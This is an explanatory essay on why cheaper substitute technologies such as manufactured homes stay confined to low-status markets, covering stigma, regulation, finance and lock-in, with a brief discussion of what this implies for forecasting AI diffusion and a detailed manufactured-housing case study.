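# Why cheaper substitute technologies stay confined to low-status markets, and whether AI could be confined too

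## What does it mean for a cheaper technology to stay confined?

A substitute technology does a job that people already do some other way. Steel made from melted scrap substitutes for steel made from iron ore, and a factory-built house substitutes for one that carpenters build on the lot. Many cheaper substitutes take over the established method's market, but a few stay confined for decades to the poorer, less visible or less respected part of it. The usual examples are manufactured housing, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and generic drugs, though these four are less alike than they may seem.

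According to the best-known theory of how cheap products behave, the cheap, inferior version improves and ends up with the main market. A technology that stays cheap and marginal is therefore a puzzle.

### How a cheap product normally wins

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School introduced the theory of disruptive innovation in 1995. *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) explains that established companies keep improving their products for their most demanding customers, who pay the most. Eventually the products do more than the least demanding customers need, and an entrant can offer those customers something simpler at a lower price. The established companies make little effort to keep them because the margins are thin.

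Until the established companies withdraw from the bottom tier of a market, their high prices let entrants undercut them and still make good money. After that, the entrants compete only with each other, and prices fall. To restore their margins, they make a better product and sell it one tier up, where the same thing happens again. Mainstream customers switch to the cheaper product only once it is good enough. Christensen calls this process low-end disruption. "Low-end entry" is a plainer name that describes how the process starts without implying how it ends.

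Steel is the standard example. A traditional integrated mill smelts iron ore with coke in a blast furnace, then turns the pig iron into steel in a second furnace. A minimill melts scrap in an electric arc furnace, which is economical at a much smaller scale. Early minimill steel was good enough for bars but not for sheet. *Reallocation and Technology* (Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2013) follows American steel plants through census records from 1963 to 2002. Minimills' share of hot-rolled bar rose from 24 percent in 1977 to 81 percent in 2002. Their share of sheet was still only about 15 percent in 1997 and rose substantially only after that. Integrated mills now make roughly 28 percent of American steel, according to the US Geological Survey's *Iron and Steel* (Tuck, 2026).

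*Reallocation and Technology* (2013), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the steel study, dates the first minimill to the late 1950s. Nucor, a minimill company, needed more than forty years to match the revenue of the largest integrated steelmakers, while Compaq, which sold personal computers, caught up with the minicomputer maker DEC in twelve. Christensen and colleagues attribute the difference to the underlying technology, because the casting process that minimills depended on improved more slowly than digital electronics. A cheap product that is still at the bottom of its market after twenty years may therefore yet move up.

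Few of the theory's own examples fit it fully, either. For *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* in MIT Sloan Management Review, King and Baatartogtokh took 77 cases from two of Christensen's books and asked one or more experts on each what had happened. Only seven cases showed all four of the theory's elements. In 29, the established companies did not founder; some coexisted with the newcomer, and some gained from it. Christensen and his co-author had picked these cases as illustrations, so cheap entrants in general probably have a worse record. *Disruptive Innovation*, a 2018 research review by Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, lists a 2011 study by Sood and Tellis, who found that potentially disruptive technologies rarely disrupt firms, though a price below the prevailing technology's makes disruption more likely.

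So cheap entrants often take over a market, but far from always. This makes confinement less puzzling, but not every case is easy to explain. Most failures to take over have mundane causes, and the interesting cases are the ones those causes don't account for.

### Three tests

"Never caught on" is too loose a description to pick those cases out. Confinement, in the sense that matters here, is the situation of a technology that keeps a cost advantage for a decade or more and yet stays out of most of the market it could technically serve. There are three things to check:

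1. Cost: the product is cheaper than the established one at comparable quality.
2. Time: this has been true for at least a decade.
3. Exclusion: the product is absent from most of the uses it could technically serve.

In the cost test, quality has to mean what the product measurably does, such as how well a house stands up to wind, how much a field yields, or how much of a drug's active ingredient reaches the patient's blood. It can't include the product's reputation. Some buyers do care what the neighbours think, and to them a house with a poor reputation is a worse house. But if quality included reputation, stigma (a loss of standing, or a suspicion of harm, that attaches to a product whatever its measured quality) could never explain why a cheaper product stays confined, because every stigmatised product would be inferior by definition.

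A product's cost could mean what it costs now or what it would cost under lighter rules. The current cost is the better measure because anyone can look it up, whereas the two sides of a regulatory dispute will never agree on an estimate of the cost under different rules. A technology that regulation has made more expensive than the product it would replace therefore does not count as cheaper, even if regulation is the whole reason. Its history may still show how regulation removes a cost advantage, but not how a product with a cost advantage fails to sell.

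A technology can pass the ten-year test for confinement and still spread later, as minimills did in steel. By NBER's estimate, minimills were on average 11 percent more productive than integrated plants when they began taking over bar steel in the 1960s, yet in 1977 they still had only a quarter of that product. On a strict reading they were confined then, but twenty-five years later they had about four fifths of it. Passing the test therefore doesn't predict whether a technology will stay confined. It also helps to check whether its share is rising, because a share that climbs year after year means the product is spreading slowly, while a flat share needs some other explanation.

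The exclusion test counts a product as confined only if it is kept out of a market it could technically serve. Until the mid-1980s, the electric furnaces that minimills used could not produce steel good enough for sheet, so the absence of minimills from the sheet market in 1975 was not confinement. After that, they could make certain types of sheet. The market a product could serve changes as the product does, and one has to draw that market's boundary use by use. The test does not depend on what keeps the product out, which might be a statute, a lender who won't make the loan, or buyers who would be embarrassed to own it.

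### Two situations that look the same from outside

A product can stay in a niche for decades and look confined when it is simply worse, as medical ultrasound shows. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt radiation imaging. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, X-ray tomography and then magnetic resonance imaging improved so much that ultrasound ended up in specialised uses such as prenatal care. The head of medical imaging at a major American hospital saw "no chance" of its displacing radiation in the foreseeable future. Ultrasound stayed in its niche because the other machines made better pictures for most purposes, not because regulators held it back or people thought less of patients who had it.

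The other case that only looks like confinement is a product that was once cheap and has become expensive. American higher education is a mild example. Over more than a century, founders set up land-grant universities, teachers' colleges and two-year colleges for people whom traditional four-year colleges did not serve. Many of these newcomers then spent heavily on research, dormitories, athletics and faculty to resemble the elite institutions. Christensen and colleagues treat the result as an anomaly for their theory, since the ranking of institutions hardly changed. But an entrant that takes on its rivals' costs gives up the advantage that was supposed to carry it upmarket, so its failure to take over needs no further explanation.

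These cases differ in what would end them. Better engineering helps a product that is confined because it is worse, and lower costs help one that is too expensive. Neither does much for a product that already works and is already cheap. That product needs rules, lending practices or prevailing opinion to change, which happens more slowly than the technology improves.

### The four usual examples

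Manufactured homes are built in factories to a federal code and transported to their sites on a permanent chassis. For decades they have cost much less per square foot than site-built houses, yet they remain a small minority of new American homes, and most are on rural land or in dedicated parks. They pass all three tests, though the comparison of quality is the most debatable part.

Nuclear power passes the time and exclusion tests in the United States, where it has supplied a limited share of electricity for decades although reactors could technically supply much more. It fails the cost test because new American plants are now more expensive than the alternatives. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, attributes the expense to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which tightened its rules until new plants stopped being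 economical. Other accounts put more weight on the plants' size, complexity and slow construction.

Whether genetically modified crops count as confined depends on the market. American farmers grow almost only modified varieties of maize, soybeans and cotton, mostly for feed, fibre and fuel, so the technology isn't confined there. In most of Europe, and in crops that people eat more or less as harvested, such as wheat, modified varieties are rare or missing, which satisfies the time and exclusion tests. The cost test is hard to apply in those markets, because the price advantage of a seed can't be observed where it isn't sold.

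Generic drugs are copies of brand-name medicines whose patents have run out, with the same active ingredient at a much lower price. Into the early 1980s they filled only a small share of American prescriptions, and on a reasonable reading they passed all three tests. They now fill about nine in ten and no longer pass the exclusion test, which makes them the only one of the four examples to have escaped confinement.

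Only one of the four cases fits the definition without qualification. The others are a cost problem, a split market and an escape from confinement, so it is misleading to cite all four as examples of stigma beating price.

### Why an AI forecaster would care

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, so last year's frontier model is ordinary now. These models can write, program, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on instruction. Three things can happen to them, and people often confuse the three when arguing about AI.

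Capability is what a model can do when tested. Diffusion is the spread of the technology into everyday use. A model may be able to review a contract competently on the day its developer releases it, while law firms take years to let it do so because they have to satisfy clients, insurers and professional rules. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far greater ability. Some forecasters expect that to take a year or less and others expect decades. Most use the word to mean growth in capability, but some measure takeoff by the growth of world economic output, which also depends on diffusion.

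Much of the disagreement about AI comes down to these distinctions. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* observes that even people who are fairly relaxed about catastrophic risk now often expect human-level AI within ten years. They differ from more worried people in how long they expect the period after that to last. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* goes further and argues that nearly everything that matters happens during diffusion. It describes a long causal chain from a gain in capability to an effect on society, with both benefits and risks arising when people deploy a system, so institutions get many chances to intervene. It applies this argument even to AI that improves itself.

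History offers some support for expecting a long delay between a technology becoming capable and its economic effects. Electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* uses that figure to temper expectations of rapid change, though it still expects AI to spread faster. But a technology can spread slowly without staying confined, and electricity eventually reached nearly everything. If AI follows electricity, a forecaster should push the economic effects back by some years. If it follows manufactured housing, large parts of the economy might never adopt it, however good and cheap it becomes, and a forecast that infers economic impact from capability would be wrong about the size of the effect as well as the date.

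No earlier technology is much like frontier AI, so forecasters have to use a reference class, or set of past cases, to estimate how strongly society might resist it. Houses and crops can serve as such cases. Forecasters already commonly use nuclear power and modified crops this way. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* lists both, along with human gene editing and geoengineering, among technologies that public worry has slowed despite excitement about them. AI Impacts' *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* looks at valuable technologies that people chose not to pursue, and suggests that social attitudes and regulation strongly influenced those choices.

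The size of this effect matters even to people who expect very large changes. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) concludes that AI able to substitute broadly for human labour could plausibly speed up economic growth by about a factor of ten. The paper considers nine counterarguments, including regulation, and finds none decisive. It also warns against high confidence, and the first uncertainty it lists is the intensity of the regulatory response. Past cases of resistance are among the few sources of evidence on how intense that response might be.

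The analogy with AI is weak in one respect. A zoning board can keep a factory-built house off a street, and the manufacturer has no other way to reach buyers there. An AI developer, however, can use its newest model for its own research without approval from any customer, insurer or licensing board, a practice known as internal deployment. Barriers that limit AI's diffusion could therefore limit takeoff, meaning growth in AI capability, only partly or not at all.

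## How can a cheaper product fail to win the main market?

A cheap product can fail to win mainstream customers even after it becomes good enough, the point at which they switch in the usual account of low-end disruption. Buyers may lose standing or fear harm, and an insurer or a bank may charge them extra. A law may forbid the sale, or a competitor may have pushed up the seller's costs. Most of these obstacles can be expressed as sums of money, so one can add them up to see how much of a market they take away.

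### Loss of standing

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), Veblen compared a hand-wrought silver spoon costing ten to twenty dollars with a machine-made aluminium spoon that cost ten to twenty cents and worked at least as well. He thought that if people learned their hand-wrought spoon was an imitation, they would value it less by 80 or 90 percent or more, although the spoon had not changed. He concluded that much of people's enjoyment of costly things comes from the cost, and that they come to dislike cheap things for being cheap, even things they use in private. He noted that people found candlelight flattering at dinner only after candles had stopped being the cheapest way to light a room.

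The percentages are guesses, and Veblen offered examples rather than measurements. Leibenstein's *Bandwagon, Snob, and Veblen Effects in the Theory of Consumers' Demand* (1950) brought the idea into economic theory by separating demand for a product's own qualities from demand that depends on what other people buy. In the snob effect, people want a product less because others are buying it. This hurts a cheap product, because its low price attracts other buyers. In the bandwagon effect, people want a product more because others are buying it. Bagwell and Bernheim's *Veblen Effects in a Theory of Conspicuous Consumption* (1996) works out when luxury brands that are no better than budget ones can sell for more to people who want to advertise their wealth. Under a standard assumption about preferences, this ordinarily can't happen, so status does not protect the expensive product in every market.

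The same product can embarrass one buyer and not another. In *Stigma*, a sociological study from 1963, Goffman defined stigma as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting", but added that it is really a relation between the attribute and what people expect of its owner. In some American jobs people without a degree hide that they lack one, while in others the few graduates hide their degrees. Goffman also wrote that some of the discredit spreads to a stigmatised person's family and friends, and more weakly to the people connected with them. He was writing about people, but if products work the same way, neighbours and shopkeepers may object to a product they would never have to buy.

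### Suspicion of harm

A product can also acquire a stigma by seeming dangerous. Danger alone is not enough, since people use ladders and cars without shame. According to *The Affect Heuristic*, a 2001 book chapter, people shun a stigmatised thing partly because it should have been good but now seems "blemished or tainted".

The standard case is Alar, a chemical that American apple growers used to regulate growth. In 1989 the television programme *60 Minutes* reported that it could cause cancer, and millions of people stopped buying apples. *Coping with Stigma* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1999) reports that the evidence came from animals given acutely toxic doses and that no study of human populations supported it. *Stigma Happens* (Slovic, Flynn and Gregory, 1994) reports that the wholesale price of apples fell by about a third and that growers lost more than 100 million dollars, roughly a tenth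 of a year's revenue. The growers limited the damage by giving up Alar, but producers can't do this when the suspect ingredient is the technology they sell.

People also perceive more danger when experts report the result of an animal test as a probability of cancer than when they report the same result as a dose with a safety factor. Trust takes a long time to build and a single mishap can destroy it, so Kunreuther and Slovic recommend spending more on preventing accidents than the direct damage alone would justify.

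Some scares are justified. In late 1995 about 1.4 million British households stopped buying beef after press reports that it might transmit a fatal brain disease. Kunreuther and Slovic called the science inconclusive in 1999, but researchers have since established that infected cattle passed the disease to people. A product may have defects that nobody has measured yet, and it may take years to learn whether a stigma was unfair.

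Researchers disagree about how much these fears change behaviour. Metz had argued that fear of nuclear facilities does not show up in where people live or in local economies. *Stigma Happens*, a reply by Slovic and colleagues, argues that people cannot always move away from what they fear, and that growth in Las Vegas doesn't prove that plans for a nuclear waste repository in Nevada did no harm, because nobody had estimated how fast the city would have grown without them. That objection is fair, but without such an estimate nobody had shown a loss either. The apple case is better evidence, because sales fell straight after one broadcast.

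### Rules, and the rivals who gain from them

A rule can add to a product's cost or ban the product. A product that is cheap enough can absorb an added cost, such as an inspection fee or an expensive test, but a lower price doesn't make a banned product legal to sell. A ban often takes the form of a refusal by a gatekeeper, someone other than the final user whose consent the product needs, such as a zoning board or a licensing agency.

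Established producers may want such rules. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares selling below cost with raising a competitor's costs. A firm that sells below cost loses money now in the hope of profits later, and a large firm loses money faster than its victim. Raising a competitor's costs is profitable immediately, even if the competitor stays in business. A mandatory product standard can shut out rivals while costing the incumbent almost nothing.

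They analyse a dominant firm alongside many small competitors who take the market price as given. When the competitors' costs rise, they supply less and the price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price rise, at its existing output, is larger than the rise in its own average cost. Their condition can be written as:

price rise = rivals' extra cost ÷ (1 + D ÷ ((1 − m) × S))

Here m is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1 percent, total demand falls by D percent and the rivals' supply grows by S percent. Suppose m is 80 percent, D is 0.5 and S is 2. A standard that costs the rivals 10 per unit then raises the price by about 4.4, and the dominant firm profits as long as compliance costs it less than 4.4 per unit. With a 95 percent share, the same standard raises the price by only 1.7. So an incumbent gains little today from burdening a substitute that already has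 a small market share. It might still want to stop the substitute from growing, but this one-period calculation leaves that out.

This theory describes incentives but doesn't show how often firms act on them. Allegations are easy to find. *Exclusion and Antitrust*, an article on competition law, recounts the claim that in 1914 the aluminium producer Alcoa contracted with electric utilities to withhold power from its rivals. The economist James Schmitz accuses American builders of conventional houses of sabotaging factory production. Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott applied similar reasoning to whole economies. They argued that a group of workers or other suppliers with monopoly rights over an existing production method can keep out a better one, which leaves the country poorer.

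### Liability, insurance and credit

Sometimes a product is legal and buyers want it, but nobody will insure it or lend against it on ordinary terms. In Kunreuther and Slovic's example, buyers avoid old industrial sites because they might have to pay to clean up contamination, and banks avoid them because the bill could fall on the lender if the buyer goes bankrupt. Many city plots end up with no market value even where the benefits of redevelopment exceed the expected cleanup cost, because the uncertainty itself also deters buyers. A new technology with a short safety record may face the same problem, since insurers have little to base a premium on.

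Small differences in credit terms can offset a cheaper product's price advantage. If a buyer borrows 60 for twenty years at 8 percent instead of 5, the extra payments are worth about 16 in today's money, enough to cancel a discount of about a fifth.

### The adoption condition

A buyer takes the substitute when

price of the standard product − price of the substitute > stigma cost + added cost of risk and finance

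and only where the rules allow the sale. The stigma cost is the smallest discount that would persuade this buyer to put up with the loss of standing or the suspicion of harm. It differs from person to person, as Goffman's account would suggest. The costs that rivals or regulators impose on the seller are already in the substitute's price.

Suppose the standard product costs 100 and the substitute 60, and the two work equally well. Because of stigma, buyers want a discount before they will choose the substitute, and the discount they need is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The substitute is 40 cheaper, so it wins the 40 percent of buyers who need a discount of less than 40. If insurance and credit cost 15 more for the substitute, its price advantage falls to 25 and its market share to 25 percent. If a ban then covers half of all places, chosen without regard to local stigma, half of the remaining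 sales disappear, leaving 12.5 percent.

The substitute is still 40 percent cheaper than its rival, but only one buyer in eight has it. More than one barrier keeps its share this low. Stigma alone would leave it with two fifths of the market, and a ban in half of all places would leave half the market open.

### Why low sales keep the price up

Producers usually get better at making something the more of it they make. A learning curve expresses this as the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. Over the same number of years, a product with 40 percent of the market accumulates 3.2 times the output of one confined to 12.5 percent, which is 1.68 doublings. At an illustrative learning rate of 20 percent, the confined product's unit cost is therefore higher by a factor of 1.25 to the power of 1.68, or about 45 percent. At a rate of 10 percent, it would be 19 percent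 higher.

If the confined product costs 60 today, it would have cost about 41 had it held a 40 percent share all along. At 41, without the ban or the extra finance cost, 59 percent of buyers would choose it. If both barriers were removed tomorrow, its share would rise only to 40 percent, partly because the barriers had kept the product expensive. An observer might wrongly blame stigma for all the buyers who still chose something else.

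Economists call a state that sustains itself like this lock-in. It doesn't require stigma or a ban. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) uses the typewriter keyboard as its example. Touch typing began in the late 1880s on machines with the QWERTY layout. Typists learned that layout because offices had those machines, and offices, though free to buy others, bought them because typists knew the layout. Makers of other typewriters could change their keys cheaply, whereas typists could not easily retrain, so the makers switched to QWERTY. David attributes the outcome to the need for the parts of the system to fit together, the fact that each layout became cheaper to use as more people used it, and the difficulty of reversing the investment in skills.

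Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modeled the idea mathematically. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Some people initially prefer one and some the other. Once chance has put one technology far enough ahead, it becomes the better choice even for people who initially preferred its rival, and everyone picks it from then on. The winner need not be the better technology in the long run, and small taxes or subsidies may no longer change the result.

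*Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of this literature, gives a numerical example of how a better technology can lose. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten adoptions. Technology B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. After ninety adoptions B would be worth 31 and A only 19, but the first person picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever adopts B.

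Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that an owner of B could foresee this, sell B below cost to the first users and recover the money later. This example supports them, since B catches up with an unused A after only about twenty adoptions. They also dispute David's evidence. Apple's advertising for the rival Dvorak keyboard promised 20 to 40 percent faster typing, but Puffert reports that the studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite found an advantage of 2 to 6 percent at most. He replies that early adopters and suppliers often can't tell which technology will turn out better. Each side is right in some cases. A patient owner with good information can escape lock-in by discounting, but stigma and finance costs make the necessary discount larger, and no discount is enough where there is a ban. Arthur assumed that nobody owned or manipulated either technology, so lock-in in his model happens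 without a rival raising anyone's costs.

The learning curve alone delays a cheap product but doesn't confine it permanently. Even with 12.5 percent of the market, its makers keep producing and their costs keep falling, though if shares stay constant, progress that would have taken ten years takes thirty-two. Confinement can become permanent if the standard product improves just as quickly, which may happen because its makers have more output to learn from. It can also become permanent if people adapt to the existing arrangement, as typists did to the QWERTY keyboard. In regulatory lock-in, builders train for the existing rules, lenders write their forms around them, and people who have adapted to the rules then defend them. In liability lock-in, people stay with the established product because they fear lawsuits or losing insurance.

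### What breaks the loop

The table below shows how much each way of escaping confinement would help the product in the worked example. Each row changes one thing about the confined product, which has a price of 60, an extra finance cost of 15 and a ban in half of all places.

| Change | Share of the market |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| An insurer or the state takes over the extra cost of 15 | 20% |
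| The price falls from 60 to 40 | 22.5% |
| Disguise halves every buyer's stigma cost | 25% |
| Regulators lift the ban | 25% |
| Someone with no stigma cost chooses on behalf of buyers | 50% |

Price cuts help less than one might expect. Even if the product were free, its share would be only 42.5 percent, barely more than it would have had at a price of 60 without the ban and the finance cost. A lower price may also increase the stigma, as Veblen's phrase "cheap and nasty" suggests.

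Disguise works because stigma depends on what people can see. Goffman distinguishes people whose stigma is obvious from people who could conceal it, and some products can likewise be made to look like the standard one. People may still discover the disguise, as with the imitation spoon, and a rule that requires a label makes disguise impossible.

A change of gatekeeper has the largest effect in the table because a gatekeeper can either remove the effect of stigma or block the substitute. When a purchasing department chooses for people who never see the brand, stigma doesn't affect the choice, and the substitute wins wherever it is legal. But a board can also refuse a product that residents would happily buy. The outcome therefore depends on who decides and whether that person gets the savings or the blame.

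Liability is easier to shift when people fear losing money. Kunreuther and Slovic suggest insurance for buyers of suspect land, backed by inspections and clear cleanup standards. A low premium would also show the public that someone with money at stake considers the risk small. In 1990 Champion International promised to compensate people living within two miles of its new landfill if their homes lost value because of it. Payment is less effective when people consider the thing itself wrong. In the same year three county commissioners in North Dakota accepted a grant only to study hosting a nuclear waste storage site, and voters removed all three from office.

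### What is missing from the model

The assumption that stigma costs are evenly spread keeps the arithmetic simple. If most buyers cared very little about stigma and a few cared a lot, the substitute would take most of the market at a small discount. The model also keeps stigma costs fixed, whereas Leibenstein's effects would make them change with sales. With a bandwagon effect, each new buyer makes the product more respectable, so confinement can end suddenly. With a snob effect, growth gets harder as sales rise.

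The model keeps the standard product's price at 100, although the product's makers might cut it when they start to lose customers. It also leaves out whatever they learn from their larger output. It treats the two products as equally good, but people dispute this for most real substitutes.

The most important assumption for real cases is that the ban falls on places at random, but bans seem more likely where people already dislike the product. If the ban covered exactly the half of the market where stigma is strongest, the substitute's share would stay at 25 percent, because nobody there would have bought it anyway. If it covered the other half, the share would be zero. The same law can therefore account for all of a product's absence or none of it. To tell which, one has to know both where the law applies and how many people there would otherwise have bought the product.

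## Why did factory-built homes stay a small part of American housing?

Manufactured homes cost much less than houses built on site, but zoning keeps them off many of the lots where people might want one. It is unclear whether zoning is what keeps them scarce, because buyers, neighbours and lenders have also had reasons to avoid them. The industry has also collapsed twice, and people still disagree about why it never recovered from the first.

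### How much cheaper they are

*Comparison of the Costs of Manufactured and Site-Built Housing* (Herbert, Reed and Shen, 2023), from Harvard's Joint Center for Housing Studies, compares three types of factory-built home with site-built houses of the same size. A single-section home leaves the factory in one piece, and a double-section home arrives as two halves that workers join on site. CrossMod is a newer type that the industry designed to look like a site-built house, with a steeper roof, a porch and a garage. The costs of the factory-built homes, including delivery and installation, came from a 2020 survey of 22 manufacturers, retailers and lenders. The costs of the site-built houses, which had the same number of bedrooms and bathrooms, came from the construction industry's cost-estimating software.

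A single-section factory-built home of 1,216 square feet cost $56,956, against $161,796 for its site-built equivalent. A double-section home of 1,568 square feet cost $109,852, compared with $183,857 for its site-built equivalent. The table gives the cost of each type as a percentage of the site-built cost, first without land and then with it.

| Type | No land | $65,000 lot (median county) | $185,000 lot (90th percentile) |
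|---|---|---|---|
| Single-section | 35% | 54% | 70% |
| Double-section | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| CrossMod | 73% | 80% | 86% |

A double-section manufactured home saves a buyer about $74,000 over a site-built house, whatever the lot costs. That saving is 40 percent of the price of the site-built house alone, but only 20 percent once an expensive lot is included. A buyer who dislikes the idea of a manufactured home may accept one at 40 percent off but not at 20. The effect is probably stronger in dense cities, because expensive land favours building upwards and nearly all manufactured homes have one storey.

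The comparison of factory-built and site-built homes could not control for the materials in walls, cabinets and shower stalls, so cheaper materials may explain some of the cost gap. About a sixth of the saving on a single-section home comes from simpler foundations and site work, which cost $4,000 instead of $21,449. But much of the saving comes from factory efficiency, because manufacturers buy in bulk, waste less, need less skilled labour and don't lose days to rain.

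### The boom, the collapse and the quarrel over shares

Manufactured homes developed from the travel trailers of the 1920s. Poor families lived in trailers during the Depression, and the federal government housed hundreds of thousands of defence workers in them during the Second World War. Annual shipments of mobile homes, as people then called them, grew sixfold between 1960 and 1972. Factories shipped 580,000 in 1973, and the Commerce Department expected 750,000 to 850,000 a year by 1980.

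Then a recession hit the whole housing market. Mobile home shipments fell by 63 percent, to 213,000 in 1975, and 40 percent of manufacturers went out of business. Conventional building fell by about half, but by 1979 it had recovered to 85 percent of its old peak, while mobile homes were at 45 percent of theirs. Shipments then stayed around 250,000 a year through the 1980s, climbed to 373,000 in 1998 and fell to 49,700 in 2009. Factories shipped 106,000 homes in 2021 and 112,000 in 2022.

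In 1973, the industry's peak, mobile homes made up 22 percent of all new housing units, including apartments. The comparable figure for 2021 is about 6 percent, a drop of nearly three quarters. Accounts of the peak put the industry's share anywhere from about a fifth to a half because they divide the same 580,000 mobile homes by different totals. Builders started 1.1 million conventional single-family houses that year, so mobile homes were about 35 percent of the two kinds combined. The figure of a half comes from dividing mobile homes by conventional houses alone, which gives a ratio rather than a share.

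*A Review of Barriers to Greater Use of Manufactured Housing* (Herbert, Hermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that manufactured homes fell from 7.6 percent of all existing homes in 2000 to 5.6 percent in 2021. They are 14 percent of homes in rural areas and 3 percent in the largest metropolitan areas. The median household in a manufactured home earns $40,000 a year, compared with $70,000 for other households, and college graduates head 10 percent of these households, compared with 39 percent of the rest. Manufactured homes are also more common where land is cheaper. A single-family lot costs $39,300 on average in the fifth of counties where they are most common and $434,000 in the fifth where they are rarest.

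### The HUD Code, the chassis and the loan

After the war, manufacturers rushed out mobile homes with poor insulation and unreliable plumbing, and people died in mobile home fires at about three times the rate in site-built houses. In 1974 Congress gave the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) power to regulate mobile homes, and HUD's code took effect in June 1976. The code, still the only federal building code in the United States, mostly specifies how the finished home must perform rather than prescribing each component. It overrides state and local building codes, so a factory can sell one design in many states. The fire death rate fell to about that of site-built houses.

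The law also defined a manufactured home as one with a permanent chassis. According to HUD's *Revising the Definition of “Manufactured Home” to Lower Housing Costs* (2026), the chassis is the whole transport system, made up of the hitch, frame, running gear and lights. It counts as permanent if the frame stays under the home after installation, which usually means leaving two steel I-beams in place. Axios' *New housing law could reinvent the mobile home* (2026) cites 2011 HUD research that found fewer than 5 percent of the homes ever move from their first site, so the frame is rarely used for transport again. The steel does help single-storey homes resist strong winds. Arthur Bernhardt, who published a study of the industry in 1980, estimated that the chassis made up about 12 percent of the cost of the home.

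The HUD code overrides local building codes but not zoning, so a town can't require different wiring in a manufactured home but can keep the home off a residential street. Many towns did this before HUD had any role. In the early 1970s, about 60 percent of communities barred mobile homes from private lots, and Illinois approved only one new mobile home park between 1955 and 1975.

Finance is the other obstacle. Many states and banks treat a manufactured home as personal property, like a car, unless the owner fixes it permanently to land and files the paperwork. A buyer then gets a personal property loan, or chattel loan, with a higher interest rate and a shorter term than a mortgage. Suppose the mortgage rate is 7 percent over thirty years and the chattel rate is 10 percent over twenty. A $110,000 manufactured home costs about $730 a month with the mortgage and $1,060 with the chattel loan.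 A $184,000 site-built house costs about $1,220 a month with the mortgage. So a home that is 40 percent cheaper to buy is only 13 percent cheaper per month with the chattel loan, although that loan ends ten years sooner.

### The case that HUD and the builders sabotaged the industry

James Schmitz, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, argues that HUD and the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), which represents conventional builders, used these rules to destroy a competitor that was about to take over the market for single-family houses. If he is right, conventional builders used regulation to raise their rivals' costs.

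Schmitz argues that mobile homes competed with site-built houses mostly in small towns and rural areas, where local building codes were weak or missing. A national code for factory homes therefore burdened them but not their site-built competitors, although HUD claimed to be helping the industry. The chassis also added cost and made a house look like a trailer, so people's prejudice against trailers carried over to it. It gave towns a legal basis for keeping the home out, and it gave banks a reason to lend on it as if it were a vehicle.

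Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, responded to Schmitz in a July 2022 essay and again in *On Yglesias on Manufactured Homes*, a reply to the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who had repeated Schmitz's account. Potter favours removing the chassis rule but thinks the code did not cause the decline.

His first point is that the code replaced existing rules. Nearly every state already had standards for mobile homes, mostly based on the same industry standard that HUD used as its starting point. States applied that standard differently, so manufacturers had to build several versions of a model or build every home to the strictest state's rules. They had asked for a uniform code. When HUD invited comments, more than 800 of about 1,000 responses were requests that it simply adopt the industry standard. HUD refused because it didn't want to hand its authority to a third party.

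The added cost was also small. HUD estimated it at $380 a home, and dealers estimated about $500, or 4 percent of the price of a typical single-section home. After 1976, the price per square foot of manufactured homes rose more slowly than that of site-built houses.

Zoning also loosened. Surveys by the American Planning Association found that 38 percent of communities allowed mobile homes on individual lots outside parks in 1970, and 60 percent did by 1985. The share that allowed them in residential districts without special review rose from under 1 percent to 52 percent. Some officials and courts cited the new code as their reason, since it made the homes safer and set construction standards about as strict as local ones. Potter adds that towns could discriminate against manufactured homes even if they had no chassis, because they follow a different code from other houses.

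### Judging the dispute

The timing is strong evidence against Schmitz's account. Shipments had already fallen by 63 percent in 1975, the year before the code took effect. HUD told its design reviewers to reject homes with removable wooden floor frames only in 1986, after factories had been building homes with removable chassis for years. Under the new code, the industry's share of all new housing rose from under 12 percent in 1977 to over 18 percent in 1982, close to the 1973 figure, though a deep recession helped by pushing buyers towards cheaper homes.

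But Potter's 4 percent is an average and may hide a heavier burden on small firms. Allan Wallis, who wrote a history of the mobile home, points out that every unit now needed an inspection in the factory. For a firm that built a few homes a week, the inspector's fee and the cost of filing drawings could put it out of business. In earlier recessions, small manufacturers closed and new ones opened when demand came back. After 1976 it was harder to open one, which could have slowed the recovery without raising the average price much.

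Schmitz's claims about the chassis requirement are partly right. MHI, the manufacturers' trade association, complains that state and local governments have often used the requirement to treat manufactured homes differently, and News From The States reports that it led many banks to classify the homes as personal property. The requirement is a handicap, but it can't explain the collapse, which came before anyone enforced it strictly, or the zoning bans, which began even earlier.

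The claim of deliberate sabotage has the least support. Conventional builders stood to gain from a weaker competitor, but that doesn't show they tried to weaken it. In 2026 NAHB lobbied for the law that ended the chassis rule, and its *Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Housing Supply* describes working closely with lawmakers to pass it. The law has more than fifty sections, many of which conventional builders wanted for themselves, so it is weak evidence about what they did in the 1970s. Their support does suggest that keeping the chassis rule was not a priority for them by 2026.

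In 2025 HUD proposed to stop requiring a chassis under the upper floors of multistory manufactured homes, where it serves no structural purpose and adds $4,776 to $6,672 to the buyer's cost. Several makers of modular homes and a modular building association wrote to object, in what looks like a case of regulatory lock-in. Modular homes also come from factories, but they follow state and local building codes, and their makers worried that the change would blur the distinction between the two products.

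### Lending booms

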